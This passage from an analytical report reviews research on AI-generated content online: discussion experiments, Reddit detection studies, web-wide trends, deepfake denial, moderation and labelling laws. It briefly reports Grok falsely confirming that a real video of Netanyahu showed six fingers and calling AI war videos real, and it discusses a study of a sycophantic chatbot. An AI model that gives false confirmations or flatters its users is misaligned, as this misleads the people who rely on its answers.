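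The counts don't show why someone published a page, either. A high share of AI text on the web would fit the first premise only if people's reactions had helped to select that text, and a person who uses a chatbot to write an "about us" page may not care how many people read it. He and Govindan come closest to measuring motive. They found that sites dominated by AI text are more likely than other sites to sell goods or services and less likely to belong to individuals or organisations. These sites are also less likely to try to keep visitors, for example by offering subscriptions, and seem to earn their money from single visits. A site paid for single visits loses little if a disappointed reader never returns, so it faces a different kind of selection from a companion app, which needs its users to come back.

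## What AI-generated content does to online discussion

An online forum's readers also write its posts, so a forum that disappoints readers loses writers too. AI-generated comments could make discussion worse by crowding out better ones, which is the second half of the fourth premise. The fifth premise, that nobody corrects the damage, depends on whether readers and moderators can recognise AI content and what they do when they suspect it.

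The strongest evidence comes from experiments that gave AI tools to some discussion groups and not to others. Data from real platforms cover far more people but make it harder to tell what caused a change.

### Discussion groups with an AI tool

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*. In January 2025 they recruited 680 people, representative of the US population, and put them in groups of five on a site that resembled Reddit. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Some groups had no AI. The others had one of four tools that ran on GPT-4o:

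- chat, an assistant in a sidebar that answered any question
- conversation starters, which offered ideas for replying to a comment
- feedback, which gave advice on a draft before the user posted it
- suggestions, which offered three finished replies: one that agreed, one that was neutral and one that disagreed

People could ignore the tool, and the researchers didn't tell anyone whether AI had helped to write a comment.

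The tools helped people take part. All four made comments longer, with an average of 28.6 words in groups with chat and 18.8 in groups without AI. People who had chat or suggestions became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. Conversation starters spread comments more evenly among each group's five members and made replies more likely. Some participants wrote that the tools helped when they struggled to find words or knew little about the topic. About a quarter of participants' questions to the chat assistant were attempts to check a fact, and in the discussion of oats the share was 40%.

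Every tool led to more dislikes. People in the chat and conversation-starter groups found other members' comments less informative and lower in quality than people in the groups without AI did. People in every AI group except the suggestions group also gave lower ratings to the replies they received.

Møller and colleagues describe these lower ratings as a spillover, in which AI makes the later conversation worse even among people who don't use it. This is plausible because a long, generic comment about oats gives the next person little to respond to. But everyone in an AI group had the tool, so some of the disappointing replies may have come from people using it. A cleaner test would give the tool to one member and rate only what the other four write.

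The suggestions tool also recorded which stance people preferred. Of the 1,197 replies they selected, 48.6% agreed with the comment above, 30.0% were neutral and 21.4% disagreed. The tool always offered one of each, so people with no preference would have picked each a third of the time. They chose agreement more often on basic income (51.3%) than on cats and dogs (43.3%). Unlike a chatbot's agreement with its user, this is agreement between people, and some of it is ordinary politeness. Nobody knows how often the same people would have agreed without the tool. But if a platform trained the tool on the replies people select, it would probably offer fewer objections and make the discussion less diverse.

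The AI also made people suspicious. In the groups without AI, where the rules banned outside tools, participants thought 13.8% of the other members were using AI. In the AI groups, the figure was between 37.7% and 43.6%. Yet only 13 to 16% of comments in the chat groups overlapped directly with the assistant's text, so most people seem to have used it for ideas and then written in their own words.

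The experiment is good evidence that such tools can lower the perceived quality of a discussion among strangers. It assigned whole groups rather than individuals, with only about 27 groups per version, so it contains fewer than 680 independent observations. The ratings measure readers' opinions of the comments, and nobody checked whether the comments were accurate. The setting also differs from a real forum, where people would know some of the other members and dull comments would drop out of view.

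AI can also improve what people write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which AI-written summaries raised the quality of users' comments without systematically making them more toxic. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* cites research in which comments people wrote with AI were less polarised.

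But the summaries reduced engagement, so a platform that picked its features by engagement might drop them, even though they improve comments, and keep a tool that makes comments longer and worse. This supports the second premise, that people's reactions are an imperfect guide to quality, although simulated platforms can't show what a real company would choose.

### What happened on Reddit

Field data show that AI can also send people to forums. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares Reddit communities over time and finds that Google's AI answers increased engagement, especially in communities where people share experiences. For example, someone buying a mattress can get its measurements from an AI summary but may still want to hear from people who have slept on it.

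The effect held steady from April to July 2025, then shrank after Google launched AI Mode, a conversational form of search, in August. The paper attributes the change to the new interface, which gave people enough detail to stay on Google when a short summary had left them wanting more. It argues that a gradual growth in trust would not have caused such a sudden change. Something else could have changed for the same communities in August, but the paper's explanation is reasonable.

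Experience-based communities kept their advantage in the number of commenters after August. This fits the earlier finding that Reddit's programming communities held up when Stack Overflow shrank.

Most of Reddit's members probably don't post AI text. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a free detector on about 9 million comments posted in 51 large communities between 2022 and 2024. They flagged only comments to which the detector gave at least a 99% probability of being machine-written. About 2% of active users posted all the flagged comments.

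AI text was most common in communities for technical knowledge and social support. In July 2023, it reached 6.3% of comments in r/askscience and 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice. The highest figure was 8.5%, in r/teenagers. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.3%, perhaps because people go there to express their own opinions. Communities about suicide and mental health also had very little AI text.

These figures are deliberately low. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubles them. The researchers also excluded comments of fewer than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) because detectors work badly on short text, and this removed three-quarters of the comments.

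The flagged comments were longer and more repetitive than human ones, and they usually expressed more admiration for other people. In communities where people ask for information, human comments conveyed more knowledge and more often drew on the writer's own experience. If Reddit users disliked the AI comments as much as Møller and colleagues' participants did, the votes should show it.

La Cava and colleagues found that AI comments rarely scored worse than human comments. They compared votes in 102 cases, each covering one community in one month. AI comments did better in 25 cases and worse in only one, r/worldnews in June 2023. The other 76 showed no consistent difference. Ten of the 25 cases came from a community for relationship advice. In those months, a randomly chosen AI comment was more likely to outscore a randomly chosen human comment than the reverse, by an average of 28 percentage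 points.

This comparison has serious weaknesses. It matches comments only by community and month, so the AI comments may have done better because they were longer, appeared earlier in a thread or came from better-known users. Another seven of the cases came mainly from r/teenagers, starting in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The flagged text there was often repetitive and unpunctuated. La Cava and colleagues attribute the earliest examples to older text generators, but a detector that measures how predictable a text is could also flag a joke that a teenager pasted repeatedly.

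Even so, the study found hardly any sign that voters push AI comments down. That may be because Reddit's users could choose when to use AI and post only what they liked, while the experiment's participants were given ten minutes and a button. Reddit usually places comments with more votes higher up, so a popular AI comment moves others down. Nobody checked the accuracy of the AI or human comments, so it is unknown whether the displaced comments were better.

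### Six beliefs about the web

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on the web as a whole in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled newly published English pages from the Internet Archive in 33 monthly batches between August 2022 and May 2025. Using a detector, they estimated that the AI-generated or AI-assisted share rose from almost nothing to about 35%.

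They then tested six common beliefs about AI text. For each belief, they measured something in every monthly batch and calculated how closely it moved with the AI share. A correlation of 1 means the two moved together perfectly, and 0 means they had no straight-line relationship. The *p* column gives the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The last column comes from surveys of 853 Americans.

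| Belief about AI text | Monthly measure | Correlation | *p* | Americans who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It narrows the range of ideas | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| It brings more factual errors | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicts | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| It makes writing artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
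| It offers fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| It is longer and says less | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| It makes everyone's style the same | Overlap in three-character sequences between pairs of pages | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

The evidence therefore supports two of the beliefs, that pages are becoming more alike in meaning and more cheerful. Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, although both scored low (0.070 for AI and 0.053 for human, where identical texts would score 1). The AI pages' average score for positive tone was about twice that of the human pages.

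A correlation over time is weak evidence of cause. The AI share rose through most of these months, but so did many other things, and any steadily rising quantity would correlate with it. The calculation of *p* also treats each month as an independent observation, which makes the evidence that two rising trends are related look stronger than it is.

The direct comparison of pages avoids that problem, but some of the difference in tone may come from what the pages are for. Sites dominated by AI text are more likely than others to sell something, and a business site such as a hair salon's tends to be cheerful whoever writes it. The measure of meaning reflects topic more than opinion. Essays for and against universal basic income would probably count as similar, so the result doesn't show that people are finding fewer points of view.

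The finding on accuracy is only partly reassuring. Fifty paid annotators each checked claims from five articles, which comes to fewer than eight articles a month and, with up to five claims per article, at most about 38 claims a month. If the share of false claims had risen from 5% to 8%, the annotators would have found roughly one more false claim a month, and chance could easily have hidden the increase. A claim also counted as an error only if the annotator found evidence against it. A quotation from an invented expert might never count, because no source would mention it.

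The other non-significant results are also uncertain. For style, 33 months of data are compatible with a correlation from about −0.1 to 0.5, a range that includes the correlation found for meaning. The number of links is also a crude measure of traceability.

A majority of Americans believed each of the six statements. The published percentages for accuracy add up to 110, so one of them is wrong, but even if the error is in the share who agreed, that share would still be about 65%. People who rarely used AI or disliked it were more likely to believe the statements than regular users and people with a neutral or favourable view of it.

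The public may not be mistaken, because the survey asked people whether they were encountering more errors, while Dolezal and colleagues measured how common errors were on new pages, regardless of how popular those pages were.

### When people call real footage fake

Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the more immediate danger may be that people stop trusting accurate information because any of it could be AI-generated. Several experiments have tested parts of this idea.

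In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), 100 people watched either AI-generated or human-made videos, and then both groups watched human-made ones. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the later videos more and were less confident in their own judgement, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated. Some extra doubt is sensible given how realistic AI videos have become, but it harms calibration when people apply it equally to everything, including footage backed by good evidence.

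This kind of doubt helps anyone who wants to deny something that really happened. Researchers call the benefit of falsely dismissing genuine evidence the liar's dividend. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested it on 182 people, mostly German students. Participants watched a real clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, accompanied by a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a made-up statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

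People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read an apology. They also rated the video as more likely to be manipulated, by about one point on a seven-point scale. For one of the two politicians, even people who read an apology were on average undecided about whether the video was genuine.

Comparing the lie with an apology may overstate how well lying works, because an apology confirms the accusation. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that belief in the deepfake story accounts for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. They also describe earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues that included politicians who gave no response. In those experiments, a false claim of disinformation increased support when the scandal was in writing, but the results for video were inconclusive. Lying about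 a video therefore seems to work better than confessing, but perhaps not better than saying nothing.

The deepfake claim had no detectable effect on trust in the media in general, at least after one clip. News outlets may still lose readers when people misjudge individual pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many people later thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed an image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and to rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. The researchers assigned the images at random, but not people's beliefs about them, and people who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to call its photographs fake. Average demand for the newsletter hardly changed.

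In March 2026, X users claimed that a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed him with six fingers, and concluded that it was AI-generated and that he must be dead. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how two fact-checking organisations showed that the extra finger was an optical illusion. Grok then told users that the hand did have six fingers. When Netanyahu's team released more videos to prove he was alive, people called those fake too. According to Mother Jones' *Fake war videos are degrading our trust in reality* (2026), Grok had also been identifying AI videos of the war with Iran as real.

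Some people dismiss real footage as AI-generated because they think they are fighting misinformation. In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. A video then appeared of an earlier confrontation in which he kicked the tail light of a car used by federal agents. *“That's AI” (It Isn't)*, a newsletter article, describes people who dismissed this video for that reason. His family's spokesperson had confirmed that he was the man in the video, the BBC had matched his face, and a lawyer at the scene had filmed the same incident.

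These cases aren't enough to estimate how often people reject real footage. But they give reason to doubt that fact-checks will settle such disputes, because many people didn't accept the corrections that were available.

### Moderators and suspicious readers

Readers can't reliably correct for AI content they can't recognise. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people generally do no better than chance at distinguishing AI-generated content from human work. They do best with voices and worst with text, which is what most forum discussion consists of.

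Forums rely on moderators, often unpaid volunteers, to enforce their rules. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites research in which moderators often had no reliable software for finding AI content and depended on rules of thumb and laborious checking. Good figures on the hours this takes are hard to find, so the claim that AI has overwhelmed moderators rests mainly on what moderators report.

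When few comments are AI-generated, a moderator who removes the ones that seem to be may remove mostly human writing. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 comments a day, 20 of them AI-generated. If the moderator recognises 60% of the AI comments, wrongly suspects 10% of the human ones, and removes every comment they suspect, they would remove 12 AI comments and 98 human ones.

Groups may be better than individuals at recognizing AI-generated content. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined reviews in which readers accused a book of being written by AI. Lone reviewers accused two books that can't contain any text from a language model. These reviewers seem to have meant that the writing was generic. When several reviewers independently suspected the same book, they sometimes had better evidence, such as AI-generated pictures in a gardening guide or an author who apparently didn't exist. A platform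 with a button for reporting AI content, such as LinkedIn, could therefore wait for several independent reports before acting.

Suspicion of AI use can harm online discussion even when nobody removes any posts. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites studies in which merely suspecting that another person had used AI reduced trust in that person. A newcomer who writes careful, formal English as a second language may therefore get a colder reception, even though AI help with grammar might otherwise have made it easier to join in.

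People may also tire of AI-generated content. In a survey of short-video viewers, *Perceived AIGC saturation and AI content fatigue on short-video platforms* linked fatigue most strongly to the belief that many AI clips were low-quality. If tired users left for a better feed, market competition would partly correct the problem. But the survey relied on self-reports, and tired people may also judge the clips more harshly.

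### Whether labels help

If people can't recognise AI content, labelling it is an obvious remedy. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reviews studies in which users generally valued AI labels and wanted them on all AI content. Several found that labels helped people avoid misinformation. Other research is less encouraging, partly because a label indicates how something was made but not whether it is true.

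Labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 1,601 Americans using messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, according to *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). Most participants believed the labels, so the result can't be explained by people ignoring them.

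That is a fault only if the message is misleading. Someone who reads a sound argument for paying athletes has no reason to reject it just because a chatbot wrote it. A label would do little about the screenshot in Christchurch, because the woman's friends already know that the answer came from a chatbot. That may be why they find it convincing.

More specific warnings had mixed results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a sycophantic chatbot with 2,610 people. A plain notice that the system was AI did no better than no label. Warnings that it was sycophantic slightly reduced people's trust in it and their intention to return, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

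Labels can also reduce belief in true information. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites a study in which people considered headlines less accurate when they had an AI label, whether or not the headline was true. In another study, readers trusted labelled articles less even though they judged them accurate and fair, but listing the sources reduced this effect. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which a label sometimes made false posts about science more credible and correct ones less credible. This result is surprising and needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

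Labelling some images can change how people see the rest. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this with Instagram-style posts in Germany. After seeing labelled images, people considered unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. The increase was about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect.

If a label lowers belief in an AI image by 10 points, and the presence of labels raises belief in each unlabelled image by 2, the overall effect depends on how many images the platform labels. If it labels 10 out of 100 AI images, belief in those falls by a total of 100 points and belief in the other 90 rises by 180. If it labels 20, the fall is 200 points and the rise is 160. Labels therefore reduce total belief in AI images only if the platform finds more than about one in six. The real threshold may be lower, because a few labels in a long feed would probably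 have less influence on belief in the other images. People would also trust genuine unlabelled photographs more, which is a benefit.

Creators have a financial reason not to disclose that they used AI. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes studies in which identical posts drew less engagement when they had an AI label, especially posts meant to create an emotional connection. The drop was smaller when the label said the post was only enhanced with AI. A creator who labels honestly therefore gets less engagement than one who doesn't, and a feed that ranks by engagement would widen the gap, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work well.

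### What the law requires

Some governments have made disclosure compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, and organisations or professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this. They must also disclose that text is AI-generated if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026.

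The Act leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the people who post many of the strange videos in a feed would not have to disclose that they used AI. *The paradox of AI content labeling* notes that TikTok and other platforms now use tags such as "Made with AI" but apply them inconsistently. China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, go further. They require the companies that generate AI content to label it, and they also require platforms to check uploads for it.

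Marks that software can detect could help moderators more than guesswork, if the marks survive. Copying a paragraph into a comment box leaves behind any mark stored in the original file, and rewording can remove a pattern hidden in the words. Dolezal and colleagues therefore doubt that detection and text watermarks will be enough, and suggest instead certifying human work with a cryptographic record of its origin. Such a record could have helped a news organisation show that its footage of Pretti was genuine, though people who rejected his family's word might have rejected the record too.
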